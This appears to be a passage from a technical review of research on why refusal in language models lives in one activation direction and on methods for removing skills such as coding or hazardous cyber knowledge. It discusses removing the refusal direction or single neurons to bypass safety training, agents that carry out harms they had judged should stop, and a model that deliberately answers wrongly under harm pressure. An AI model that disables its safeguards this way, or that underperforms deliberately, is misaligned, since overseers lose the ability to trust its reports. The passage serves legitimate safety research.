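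Deciding whether to refuse may be easy as well. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that, in two models, a simple classifier could use the activations at any layer to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with nearly 100% accuracy. Switching off the attention heads most important for reasoning hurt performance on reasoning tasks but left this accuracy almost unchanged. The test requests may have made the classifier's task easier, because blatantly harmful requests tend to use different words from harmless ones.

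A two-way choice doesn't guarantee a compact representation, though. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compared refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The model refuses in both cases, but capturing 80% of the variation in activations took substantially more perpendicular directions for the mistaken refusals. This is only a partial objection, because activations also vary with the subject of the request, and the harmless requests may have been more diverse.

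Some yes-or-no decisions are hard to make. For example, deciding whether a program contains an exploitable flaw can require extensive knowledge of code. The simplicity of the output can therefore explain why one direction is enough to represent the decision, but not how much of the network is needed to make it.

### The same first words

Refusals in training data often begin with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) traced the refusal direction in OLMo-2-1B, a small openly available model, to this repetition.

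The output layer has a vector *w* for each token in the vocabulary, and it scores a token by how well the final activation matches that token's vector. If a training example has a refusal that begins with token *r*, lowering the loss on that token means moving the final activation like this:

push on the activation = *w*<sub>*r*</sub> − Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *p*<sub>*k*</sub>*w*<sub>*k*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is the probability the model currently gives to token *k*. The sum depends on the request, but *w*<sub>*r*</sub> is the same for every refusal that starts with *r*, whether the request was about weapons or fraud. If nearly all refusals start the same way, nearly all the examples push in a similar direction.

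Labunets measured this concentration with the stable rank. Put the pushes in a matrix *M*, with one row per example. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the rows extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and then:

stable rank of *M* = (sum of the squared singular values) / (largest squared singular value)

The stable rank is 1 if all the rows lie along one line, and 16 if they extend equally along 16 perpendicular directions. Directions along which the rows barely extend add almost nothing to the stable rank, although each adds 1 to the ordinary rank.

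A short lemma connects the stable rank to the wording of the refusals. Take a table with a row for each of *N* refusals and a column for each token, and put a 1 where a refusal's row meets the column for its first token. Each row has only one 1, so the columns are perpendicular, and the squared singular values are just the number of refusals that begin with each token. These numbers add up to *N*. Therefore:

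stable rank of the table = *N* / (count of the most common first token) = 1 / (largest first-token share)

Here is the result for 80 refusals:

| First tokens | Largest share | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| One opening for all 80 | 80/80 | 1 |
| 16 openings, one of which starts 40 refusals | 40/80 | 2 |
| 16 equally common openings | 5/80 | 16 |

The middle row shows that adding rare alternatives to a stock phrase accomplishes little, because only the share of the most common opening matters.

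The lemma describes the training targets, which the model's activations needn't follow. Labunets tested the connection by pairing 80 harmful requests with openings drawn at random from pools of 1 to 16. Random draws are uneven, so the largest pool gave a target rank below the ideal 16. Still, larger pools generally raised the stable rank of the gradients from the last layer back to the middle layers. The increase soon leveled off in the last layer, where the model's predictions stayed the same, but the stable rank was about twice as high in layer 7.

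Because training changes activations only through the parameters, Labunets also took single small training steps and measured how the activations moved. At layer 7, steps toward refusals moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps toward other answers moved them the opposite way. The stable rank of these movements was about 1 to 3 for sets of 60 requests, close to that of the differences between activations on harmful requests and the average activation on harmless ones.

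The released versions of the model are consistent with this account. The base model, which had only been pretrained, rarely refused, and removing the difference-in-means direction had a negligible effect. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the model refused nearly all the harmful requests, and removing the direction reduced refusals. The reduction was larger in later versions. These versions differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

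A more controlled experiment varied only the openings. Labunets trained copies of the finished chat model to refuse 40 ordinary chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 openings in balanced numbers. Labunets compared the copies once each refused at least 60% of the questions. With more openings, the refusal activations had a higher stable rank and removing a single direction reduced refusals less, so varied openings made refusal less one-dimensional. But the experiment used one small model that already had a refusal direction, and Labunets didn't test whether removing several directions would have worked.

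Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that some models have a refusal direction before refusal training. In these models, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened the direction rather than created it. Three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. In two of them, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, removing the refusal direction nearly eliminated these refusals, and a direction taken from the chat model could induce them.

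However, the pretraining data for those two models may have included refusals written by ChatGPT, in which case pretraining would itself have trained them to refuse. The third model, LLaMA 1 7B, learned from web text that predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half the harmful requests, but often bluntly or by claiming not to understand, and removing the direction didn't stop the refusals. The repetition account would predict this, though Kissane and colleagues note that the model's general weakness might also explain the difference.

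*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) provides broader evidence that training shapes refusal. The study used three methods to train each of three base models to refuse, with closely matched data. The methods produced different refusal directions within each model. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the direction was strongest in the middle layers after two of the methods. The third method trained the model to reason about whether a request was safe before deciding, and the direction then grew only gradually across the network. This is possibly because these answers open with reasoning about the particular request instead of a stock apology, but the study didn't test this. A signal spread over more layers could still be one-dimensional in each.

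Repetitive wording can't fully explain why refusal can be compact while capabilities are spread out, because chat models often open their programming answers with stock phrases too. Training on those answers might well create a compact direction for starting to write code, but removing that direction would hardly delete the ability to program.

### A small change to a finished model

Pretraining builds most of a model's capabilities over an enormous amount of text, while the safety training that follows is much shorter. Perhaps refusal is compact because safety training makes a small adjustment and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

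In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their fine-tuned versions. In Llama-3.1-8B, causal tracing located factual knowledge in almost the same places before and after fine-tuning, with correlations of 0.98 or more. The direction that separates true statements from false ones also stayed much the same, but the refusal direction changed. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar split in OLMo-3-7B. The model's representation of moral content formed during pretraining and rotated by about 40 degrees in fine-tuning, but otherwise kept its structure. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its nearest counterpart in the base model.

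Earlier work suggested that fine-tuned skills can occupy remarkably few parameters. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks, then copied a small selection of the fine-tuned values back into the original model:

grafted model = fine-tuned values inside the chosen region + original values everywhere else

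A region of fewer than 8,500 parameters, or 0.01% of the model, generally recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. On one sentiment task, the grafted model scored 92.4%, compared with 92.3% after full fine-tuning. When a model learned several tasks together, the regions for different tasks barely overlapped, though those for similar tasks overlapped more.

But the region still relied heavily on the rest of the network. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the parameters outside the region to zero instead of their original values, even a region with 90% of the parameters couldn't do the task without retraining. The 8,500 parameters hold the difference between a model that does the task and one that doesn't, but the task requires much more than those parameters contain.

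The result also depended on the training method. It held for plain gradient descent, but with AdamW, a more elaborate and widely used method, it held only when they added a penalty on the total change in the parameters. *Localize-and-Stitch* (2024) later compared the approach with a modified version on twelve language tasks and eight image tasks. The two performed similarly on language, and the modified version did better on images.

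Larger models show a looser kind of sparsity. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, counting training on preferences between answers as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters changed negligibly or not at all. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much the same ranges.

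Reinforcement learning changed parameters in nearly every layer, so resetting one layer could not remove what it had added. The changes to each weight matrix had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, but their effect on activations could still be compact, because ordinary rank counts even very weak directions.

These results count against the idea that refusal is compact because its training changes few parameters. Supervised fine-tuning changes most parameters, yet Labunets found a working refusal direction right after that stage. Sparse updates also aren't specific to refusal, since reinforcement learning left 86% of the parameters unchanged in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason at length. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model already produces.

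The late-addition account better explains why removing refusal does so little damage. If the model had its other abilities before it learned to refuse, they needn't depend on refusal. Exploit development differs because Anthropic never explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview for it, so there may be no separate late change to undo. Even for safety, the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding localized parts of refusal doesn't show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

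### A switch and the machinery behind it

Removing the refusal direction may be like cutting the wire from a thermostat, which turns off the heating in a whole building but leaves the heating system intact. The direction is a signal that determines whether the model refuses, and many components help to produce it and respond to it. Studies of capabilities have mostly looked for the components themselves, so the two sets of results may not be comparable.

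Safety training doesn't look especially compact when measured in neurons. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) compared models before and after preference training for safety. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons (3% to 6% of the total, depending on the model) from the later model into the earlier one restored over 90% of the improvement in safety. Han and colleagues disrupted whole families of reasoning tasks by ablating only 0.1% of neurons. These figures aren't directly comparable, because restoring a behavior usually takes more components than disrupting it, but they don't suggest that refusal depends on far fewer neurons than reasoning does.

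Part of that machinery detects harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the end of the user's request reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the whole prompt reflect whether the model will refuse. When the experimenters asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer from no to yes, while adding the refusal direction generally didn't. The harmfulness directions also varied more between kinds of risk than the refusal directions did, as one would expect if many harm detectors feed a common refusal signal.

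Two other studies support this. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* describes a feature for infectious disease in a small Gemma model. Strengthening it made the model refuse a request about a lab experiment that it would otherwise have answered. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a general feature for harmful requests, which fine-tuning assembled from more specific features learned in pretraining.

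A model can also recognize harm without refusing. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that greatly strengthening a model's recognition of harm needn't make it refuse. In *SEAM* (2026), when asked separately about harmful tasks, computer-using AI agents that reasoned before acting said that 90% to 97% of the tasks should stop. When given the tasks to do, they still carried out 18% to 51% of the harms, and they had said to stop in more than 80% of those cases.

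A model can also switch off a capability without losing it. *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings*, by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues, describes a model that answers a question correctly, then picks a wrong answer to the same question when the prompt suggests that the user will use the answer to do harm. Judged on the second version alone, the model would seem to lack the knowledge. Du and colleagues cite a related finding that preference training taught a model to bypass the components that promote toxic language but left those components in place.

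A developer might find one direction that stops a model from writing exploits and conclude that the skill is compact, when the direction only determines whether the model uses the skill.

Evidence suggests that refusal depends on few components as well as few directions. Nguyen and colleagues cite one study that links safety in Llama models to about 50 attention heads, and another in which intervening on a single neuron was enough to bypass safety training. If equally small interventions can't disable capabilities, the contrast isn't just a result of how researchers measured it. Still, a neuron that can disable refusal could be another part of the switch, just as cutting one wire can disable a large machine.

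### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nguyen and colleagues' design, which keeps the base model the same and varies the training, could be extended to a capability. A researcher would start with a small model whose pretraining data contained no stock refusals and train eight copies of it. Four would learn to refuse questions about a harmless subject, and four would learn to program in an invented language. Within each group, each copy would get a different combination of answer format and training stage. The answers would have either one opening or 16 equally common ones, and the examples would come either during pretraining or in fine-tuning afterward.

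The researcher would then count how many directions, and how many neurons, must be removed to stop each of the two behaviors. If removing a direction stopped a model from programming, the researcher would test whether the model could still explain programs in the language or finish ones that someone else had started. If it could, the direction only turned programming on or off and did not contain the ability itself.

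| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Refusal is a two-way choice | Refusal takes few directions to stop and programming takes many, however the model learned them |
| Refusals repeat the same opening | Both behaviors take fewer directions to stop with one opening than with 16 |
| Refusal is a late, small change | Both take few directions to stop after fine-tuning and many after pretraining |
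| The comparison is uneven | Both have a compact switch and widespread machinery |

The predictions aren't mutually exclusive, so the results would probably be mixed, but the design would show how much each factor contributes. Labunets tested the effect of openings on refusal in one model, and Nguyen and colleagues compared training methods in three models. Neither study included a new capability taught in the same way as refusal and measured alongside it.

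## Removing a skill by pruning or adjusting neurons

Turning off the switch that triggers a skill leaves the skill itself intact, so removing the skill requires damaging the components that carry it out. The most direct way is to find the neurons that matter most to the skill and delete them. Researchers have mostly tried this with programming, which is easy to test and has good datasets. How well it works depends heavily on which other abilities they try to keep.

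### Selective pruning

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, developed a method called selective pruning, which they first presented at a 2023 workshop as *Dissecting Large Language Models*. It gives each neuron *n* a score:

score(*n*) = importance to the forget set / (importance to the retain set + ε)

A neuron's importance is usually its average absolute activation, because most neurons stay near zero on most inputs and presumably contribute little when they do. The small constant ε prevents division by zero.

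In an invented example, one neuron has an average activation of 0.6 on code and 0.2 on other text, so it scores about 3. Another averages 2.0 on code and 1.6 on other text, so it scores about 1.25. The second neuron is more active on code, but the method deletes the first one sooner because it is less active on other text. Unlike attribution scores, this score doesn't measure how much the output depends on a neuron. A neuron that is barely active on code and even less active on other text can therefore rank high, even though deleting it changes almost nothing.

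Pochinkov and Schoots deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the scores on the pruned model, and repeated this up to 50 times. They recalculated because other neurons can take over the function of deleted ones. The forget set was GitHub code, and the retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, with its GitHub portion removed.

In the largest OPT model (6.7 billion parameters), pruning that reduced accuracy at predicting general text by 5% reduced accuracy at predicting code by about 35%. When accuracy on code had fallen by 80%, accuracy on general text had fallen by about 20%. The next table shows the largest gap between the two drops in accuracy at any stage of pruning, in percentage points, for four smaller models.

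| Model | MLP neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

An attention neuron here is a single dimension of what an attention head copies. MLP neurons were clearly better targets than attention neurons in three models, but there was almost no difference in Pythia. Deleting whole attention heads worked much worse, with gaps of 15 to 19 points on a slightly different measure, compared with 39 to 66 for MLP neurons.

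Pythia was also the only one of the four trained without dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialized, though they had expected it to add redundancy and so make skills harder to separate. The models also differ in their training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of dropout.

The best component to target may depend on the skill. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that disabling five of more than a thousand attention heads can severely impair a model's math while preserving its general knowledge and fluent writing. Those abilities are quite different from math, so checking whether programming is also preserved would be a harder test.

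These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models date from 2019 to 2023 and are far less capable than current ones. The tests measured next-token prediction, and much of code is spaces, brackets and line breaks. Ignoring the 50 most common tokens made the method look slightly more selective, so punctuation doesn't explain the result. But the tests didn't involve running any programs, and Pochinkov and Schoots leave open whether pruning removes knowledge of programming or just the ability to handle text formatted as code. They also didn't retrain the pruned models. When Michaud and colleagues pruned to keep Python rather than remove it, and then retrained, the advantage of choosing neurons by score disappeared.

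### Adjusting neurons and declining to answer

Li, Sun and Weng (2025) argue in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention* that deleting neurons to remove one skill can harm others, because neurons contribute to several skills. Their first method, Neuron Adjust, keeps every neuron and changes a neuron's value only when that value looks typical of the unwanted skill.

The method first records each neuron's input, before the non-linear function, on the forget set and the retain set. It summarizes each set of values as a bell curve, with means μ<sub>f</sub> and μ<sub>r</sub> and standard deviations σ<sub>f</sub> and σ<sub>r</sub>. When the model is in use and the neuron receives a value *v*, the method checks which curve makes *v* more likely. If it's the retain curve, *v* stays the same. Otherwise the method usually replaces it:

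new value = μ<sub>r</sub> − σ<sub>r</sub> × (*v* − μ<sub>f</sub>) / σ<sub>f</sub>

The probability of replacement is *p*<sub>f</sub> / (*p*<sub>f</sub> + *p*<sub>r</sub>), where *p*<sub>f</sub> and *p*<sub>r</sub> are the likelihoods of *v* under the two curves. Suppose a neuron's values average 3 on code with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 on math with a standard deviation of 0.5. A value of 3.5 is half a standard deviation above the code average, so its replacement is half a standard deviation below the math average, or 0.75. Flipping the value to the opposite side of the average is more disruptive than moving it to the matching point on the math curve.

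The second method, Key Space Detection, uses the activations of all the neurons in a layer together. It records these activations on the forget set and defines a box that extends a chosen number of standard deviations from their average in every dimension. If a new input produces activations inside the box, the system stops and displays "Your query is not valid."

In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, a box of 15 standard deviations contained nearly all the math questions, and no coding questions fell inside until it exceeded 20. A box that wide can still exclude code because there are thousands of neurons, and an input falls outside if just one is out of range. This could also be a weakness, since an unusually worded math question might fall outside the box for the same reason.

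Li and colleagues tested both methods on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. They also measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Neuron Adjust removed more of the target skill as it changed more neurons, with little effect on MMLU and some loss of the other skill. Key Space Detection was more selective. In most tests it cut performance on the target by over 80% and on everything else by less than 10%. When it targeted both skills at once in Llama-3-70B, accuracy fell from 61.1% to 0.5% on MBPP and from 47.5% to 8.1% on GSM8K, but only from 64.9% to 64.8% on MMLU. These figures somewhat overstate typical performance because Li and colleagues reported the best of three runs for each experiment.

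They also tried to suppress reading comprehension in one of seven languages at a time. Neuron Adjust worked well for English, Spanish and Hindi, but suppressing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly damaged comprehension of at least one other language. Key Space Detection damaged the other languages less. MMLU scores fell by less than 5% with either method.

Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection both run alongside the model and leave its weights unchanged, so they remove nothing from it, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. Neuron Adjust disrupts the computation while it is active, whereas Key Space Detection only blocks the answer. Either could still be useful as a kind of access control for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

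### Whether code and math share neurons

Li and colleagues also tried selective pruning on their tasks. It could remove math and keep coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep math, the models produced nonsense after losing only 0.01% of their neurons. They suggest that coding and math share neurons.

The nonsense is weak evidence for this. Selective pruning starts with the neurons that are most active on code relative to math, so it deletes the least shared ones first. In a model with 460,000 MLP neurons, 0.01% is 46, which seems too few to hold what the two skills have in common. More likely, the method happened to delete a few neurons that the whole model depends on. Pochinkov and Schoots saw something similar when they pruned Llama-2-7B to reduce toxic language. After two small rounds of pruning that included MLP neurons, the model's MMLU score dropped to zero, and they suspect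 the cause was the loss of a few neurons with very large activations.

There is better evidence that the skills overlap. Naganna and colleagues found that the same late-layer neurons are used for arithmetic both in symbols and in Python. In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) tested the connection more broadly in three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded how active each neuron was on English, Spanish, Chinese and code, and selected the 2% of neurons whose activity was most concentrated on code. Setting these to zero lowered GSM8K accuracy by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing the same number of random neurons did. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered it by at most 4 points more than zeroing random neurons did, which is within the test's noise.

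In the same experiment, however, zeroing one domain's neurons raised the text-prediction loss on that domain by an average of 1.8 to 3.4 nats, depending on the model, and hardly changed the loss on the other three. Someone who checked only English, Spanish and Chinese text would have concluded that code was almost perfectly separable and missed the damage to math.

### Subtracting a trained update

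*Reveal and Release* (Xie, Teng and colleagues, 2025) cites the overlap between coding and math as a reason to try removing one skill and keeping the other. The researchers trained the model on the unwanted skill and then subtracted the resulting parameter changes, rather than deleting neurons.

They used LoRA, a common and inexpensive form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* fixed and learns a change to it, which is the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*. Normally the new weights are *W* + *BA*. Xie and colleagues trained such an update on programs that the model itself had written for MBPP problems, then used *W* − μ*BA*, where μ sets the strength. They trained a second update on GSM8K's training problems and added it to repair the model's math, then trained and subtracted another coding update. The results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

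| Stage | MBPP | MBPP+ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9% | 55.3% | 74.4% |
| Subtract coding update, μ = 4 | 5.3% | 4.5% | 59.6% |
| Add math update | 10.6% | 8.5% | 68.2% |
| Subtract second coding update, μ = 0.4 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 65.1% |

MBPP+ checks the programs with many more tests. The final score of zero is impressive, but the method only partly preserved math, which fell by 9 points overall. The first subtraction alone lowered math by 15 points, even though the coding and math updates pointed in largely unrelated directions. So updates at right angles don't guarantee that the skills are independent.

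In a Mistral model, the MBPP+ score also fell to zero, but GSM8K accuracy rose from 37.6% to 44.1%, probably because the model learned to solve more GSM8K problems from the math update. The GSM8K score therefore reflects both math the model kept and math it learned during the removal.

Pruning sets selected neurons to zero, while this method makes small changes to many weights and can repair some of the damage as it goes. It doesn't require finding the skill first, so its success is little evidence of where coding is located. Unlike the two methods of Li and colleagues, it changes the weights themselves, but Xie and colleagues didn't test whether brief training would bring coding back. In the coding experiment, they also didn't test general knowledge or related abilities such as explaining a program.

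### How the retain set changes the result

Unlearning tends to do the most damage on retained examples that resemble the forget set. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) measured the distance between the model's representations of the forget set and of each retained example, and found more damage on the closer ones. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that one method had forgotten too much even though it did well on an easy test, where the retained questions came from its own training set. The damage appeared when the test included questions at a range of distances from the target. Both studies are about facts, but the coding results fit the same pattern.

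Almost any removal can therefore look selective if the retain set is very different from the removed skill. In *Where, What, and How to Forget*, Das and Roy (2026) edited only parameters that seemed to matter for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. In Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions about these subjects fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on five general benchmarks. A simpler method that changed the whole network caused similar forgetting, but the model kept only 87.4% of its general performance.

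Restricting the edit was clearly worthwhile by this measure. But the five benchmarks cover general knowledge, science questions, common sense, truthfulness and prediction of Wikipedia text, and none of them tests programming. The average could also hide a large loss in one area, since if the five count equally, a model that kept everything on four benchmarks and lost 21% on the fifth would still score 95.8%. So the result doesn't show whether a developer could remove knowledge of cyberattacks this way without harming the model's programming ability.

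### Removing one kind of coding and keeping the rest

Pochinkov and Schoots also tried to remove Python while keeping code in general, but the two separated less well than code and general text. This comparison was probably too hard, because the retain set apparently contained some of the skill they wanted to remove. Their Python data was a subset of the general code data, and they don't mention filtering it out.

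Methods that find neurons for human languages work poorly on programming languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* applied one of them to Llama-3.1-8B. Zeroing the neurons that the method identified for Python lowered the Python score by 8% but the JavaScript score by 36%, so the study developed its own scoring method.

Armstrong and colleagues argue that neurons specialize when the training texts use different tokens, as Chinese and code do, and that this explains why some skills separate and others don't. In their models, about 1% of neurons had more than 60% of their activity on just one of English, Spanish, Chinese and code. When they compared groups of academic subjects instead, none of the 939,008 neurons was that specialized, although a simple classifier could identify the subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy. They attribute this to the similar wording of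 questions in subjects such as biology and physics. On this account, few neurons would specialize in exploits, because exploits are written in the same languages as other programs. The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't vary the training data to test it.

Leaving all the shared neurons alone may not prevent harm to similar abilities. *SIMU* (2025) compared two ways of training on a benchmark where the forget and retain sets are very similar. Training that could change only the neurons critical to the forget set but not the retain set gave worse results, including worse retention, than training that could also change neurons critical to both. Perhaps the shared neurons have to change for the model to forget, and training, unlike pruning, can adjust them in a way that preserves their other uses.

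Close pairs can be easier to separate when the target is memorized text. In *UNBIND*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) suppressed particular programs that two code models had learned. Reproduction of those programs, measured by textual similarity, fell by at least 97%, while the models solved at most two fewer problems on one benchmark of ordinary programming problems and six fewer on another. Such problems are a much more relevant retain test than general knowledge, but the method changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. A model that loses the exact text of a program can also still be able to write another that does the same thing.

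The closest test of removing a skill from the weights is still Proud and Fram's attempt to remove Perl from Qwen3-8B. Their main method trains chosen layers so that activations on Perl move toward a random vector while activations on retained text stay where they were. In one set of experiments, a run counted as a success if the model lost at least half of its Perl performance but less than 10 percentage points in each of Python and Bash, and very little of its ability to predict general text. Editing a single layer succeeded in all five runs, while editing three or more layers succeeded in at most two of five. The same kinds of edit succeeded more often at removing facts about film directors.

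The single-layer result shows that Perl can be weakened without much harm to neighboring skills. However, Proud and Fram chose the layer in hindsight. They also picked the stopping points afterward from saved copies of the model, though a developer could do the same. They aimed only to halve the model's Perl performance, and after training on just eight examples, all five models regained at least half of what they had lost.

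## Removing a skill by ablating circuits and learned features

Deleting a neuron stops everything that neuron does. Even in the small quote-closing circuit, deleting the components would also cut 32 connections that the task doesn't use. If exploit development shares most of its neurons with ordinary programming, a developer needs to remove something more specific, such as a single connection between two components or a direction that many neurons write to together.

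### Cutting connections

Suppose an attention head tracks where a program last changed a variable, and its output goes to one component that helps with debugging and another that helps with exploits. Deleting the head would harm both skills. Cutting only its connection to the second component would not affect debugging.

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, tried this on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, to make it write less toxic text. The procedure has four steps:

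1. Draw the model as a graph. The input, the output, 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs make 158 nodes. Each component reads the residual stream, so it receives something from nearly every component before it, which gives 11,611 connections.
2. Give each connection a mask value *w* between 0 and 1, starting at 1. The receiving component gets *w* × (the sender's real output) + (1 − *w*) × (a neutral value, either zero or the sender's average).
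3. Train only the mask, to minimize: loss on ordinary text − α × loss on toxic text + λ × amount of cutting. The weight λ grows during training, so the mask first finds cuts that work and then gives up the ones it can do without.
4. Round each mask value to 0 or 1, cut the connections at 0, and test the model on new text.

With zero as the neutral value, the mask made 12 cuts. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.328, and from 0.944 to 0.567 for the prompts that had produced the most toxic text. Loss on ordinary text rose only slightly, from 4.264 to 4.280. A second mask, which used averages as the neutral values, made 84 cuts and reduced toxicity somewhat further.

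It is impressive that 12 of 11,611 possible cuts had such a specific effect, but they barely achieved the training objective, which was to make the model bad at predicting toxic text. Loss on toxic text rose from 4.954 to 5.027 with 12 cuts, and with 84 cuts it was slightly lower than in the original model. The model could still predict toxic text about as well as before but produced less of it, which looks more like suppressing a behavior than removing an ability. Fine-tuning on a similar objective nearly eliminated toxic output, but it made the model much worse at continuing ordinary text that followed something toxic.

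Li, Davies and Nadeau's definition of successful removal protects only behaviors that share no inputs with the target. Exploit development and ordinary programming overlap, so a method could meet this definition and still ruin a model's ability to program.

### Finding and suppressing a feature

The other approach starts with a sparse autoencoder. For an activation *h*, the autoencoder computes a long list of feature values *z*, most of them zero, and rebuilds *h* from them:

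*z* = ReLU(*W*<sub>enc</sub>*h* + *b*<sub>enc</sub>)

*h* ≈ *W*<sub>dec</sub>*z* + *b*<sub>dec</sub>

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction *d*<sub>*j*</sub> of one feature. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of *z*, which keeps most features off at any given moment.

To find the features for a subject, a researcher runs the model on a forget set and a retain set and looks for features that are active mainly on the first. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, discarded features that were active on more than about 1% of the retained tokens, then ranked the rest by how often they were active on text about bioweapons. Whenever a chosen feature had a positive value, they set it to −*c*, which amounts to:

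new activation = *h* − (*z*<sub>*j*</sub> + *c*)*d*<sub>*j*</sub>

Setting *c* = 0 deletes the feature's contribution. In their case study, the feature responded to text about natural selection and mutation, and the model answered a related question correctly with a probability above 0.99. Deleting the feature left that unchanged. The answer changed only when they set the feature to about −20, almost twice as far from zero as its largest recorded value, and the model was then just as confident in a wrong answer.

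Deleting the feature was not enough, which suggests that it did not hold the knowledge. Farrell and colleagues considered whether the feature might serve as a detector, with the large push then disrupting whatever the model was doing. They tested this by using the chosen features to decide when to intervene, but pushing along the directions of random features. The random directions worked much less well in one Gemma model, so the direction mattered there, but they worked as well as the real ones in another.

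They could suppress much of the model's hazardous biology knowledge by intervening on 10 to 20 features, but the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU, a fine-tuning method much like the one Proud and Fram used on Perl.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, got much better results by suppressing features less often. They measure the share of tokens in a prompt that activate any chosen feature, and suppress the features only if that share is higher than in 95% of retained texts. On 522 hazardous biology questions that Gemma 2 2B had always answered correctly, accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 50% for RMU and 59% for the earlier feature method. Accuracy stayed above 99% on similarly selected questions about history, geography, computer science and aging.

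For hazardous cybersecurity, though, Muhamed and colleagues replaced the computer science questions in the retain test with biology questions, so the test left out the subject in which performance was most likely to drop. Their method also leaves the weights unchanged, like the methods that Li, Sun and Weng used on code.

### Using features to change the weights

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, used features as a guide for fine-tuning. They collected the directions of the features most and least active on text about cyberattacks. Training then pushed the model's activations on such text toward a random vector built from the least relevant directions, and penalized weight changes that fell outside the most relevant ones. Here are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

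| Version of the model | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | School math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.6% | 56.8% | 43.8% |
| One feature suppressed at run time | 29.9% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| RMU | 27.1% | 56.0% | 39.8% |
| Fine-tuning guided by features | 23.9% | 55.6% | 42.1% |

The zero for math is a reason for caution about run-time suppression, although this version seems to have subtracted the feature's direction whether or not the feature was active, which is cruder than what Farrell and colleagues did. Suppression was also easy to get around by rewording the questions, for instance as part of a story, which brought accuracy to 33% to 42%, close to the original model's starting level. The fine-tuned model's accuracy stayed at or below 25%.

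That is what guessing would score on questions with four options, so the fine-tuned model had no measurable knowledge left to remove. But the original model scored only 13 points above guessing. Removing so little knowledge with little damage is weak evidence that the same could be done to a model that can write exploits.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant test of whether related knowledge is retained. The method fine-tunes models so that the chosen features become less active on hazardous text while activations on related harmless text stay the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity fell from 41% to 29%, while accuracy on high school and college computer science fell only from 54% to 53%. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 68% to 31%, and accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 77% to 74%.

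This is encouraging, but it's unclear how much the features contributed to the cybersecurity result. Ashuach and colleagues found that in Llama, their method made similar trade-offs on cybersecurity to two methods that don't use features. The training texts were also easy to tell apart, because they came from GitHub searches for phrases such as "firewall bypass" for the forget set and "data structures" for the retain set. A model could learn to treat the two sets differently based on vocabulary alone. The study also tested knowledge of computer science but not the ability to program.

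### Editing part of a neuron

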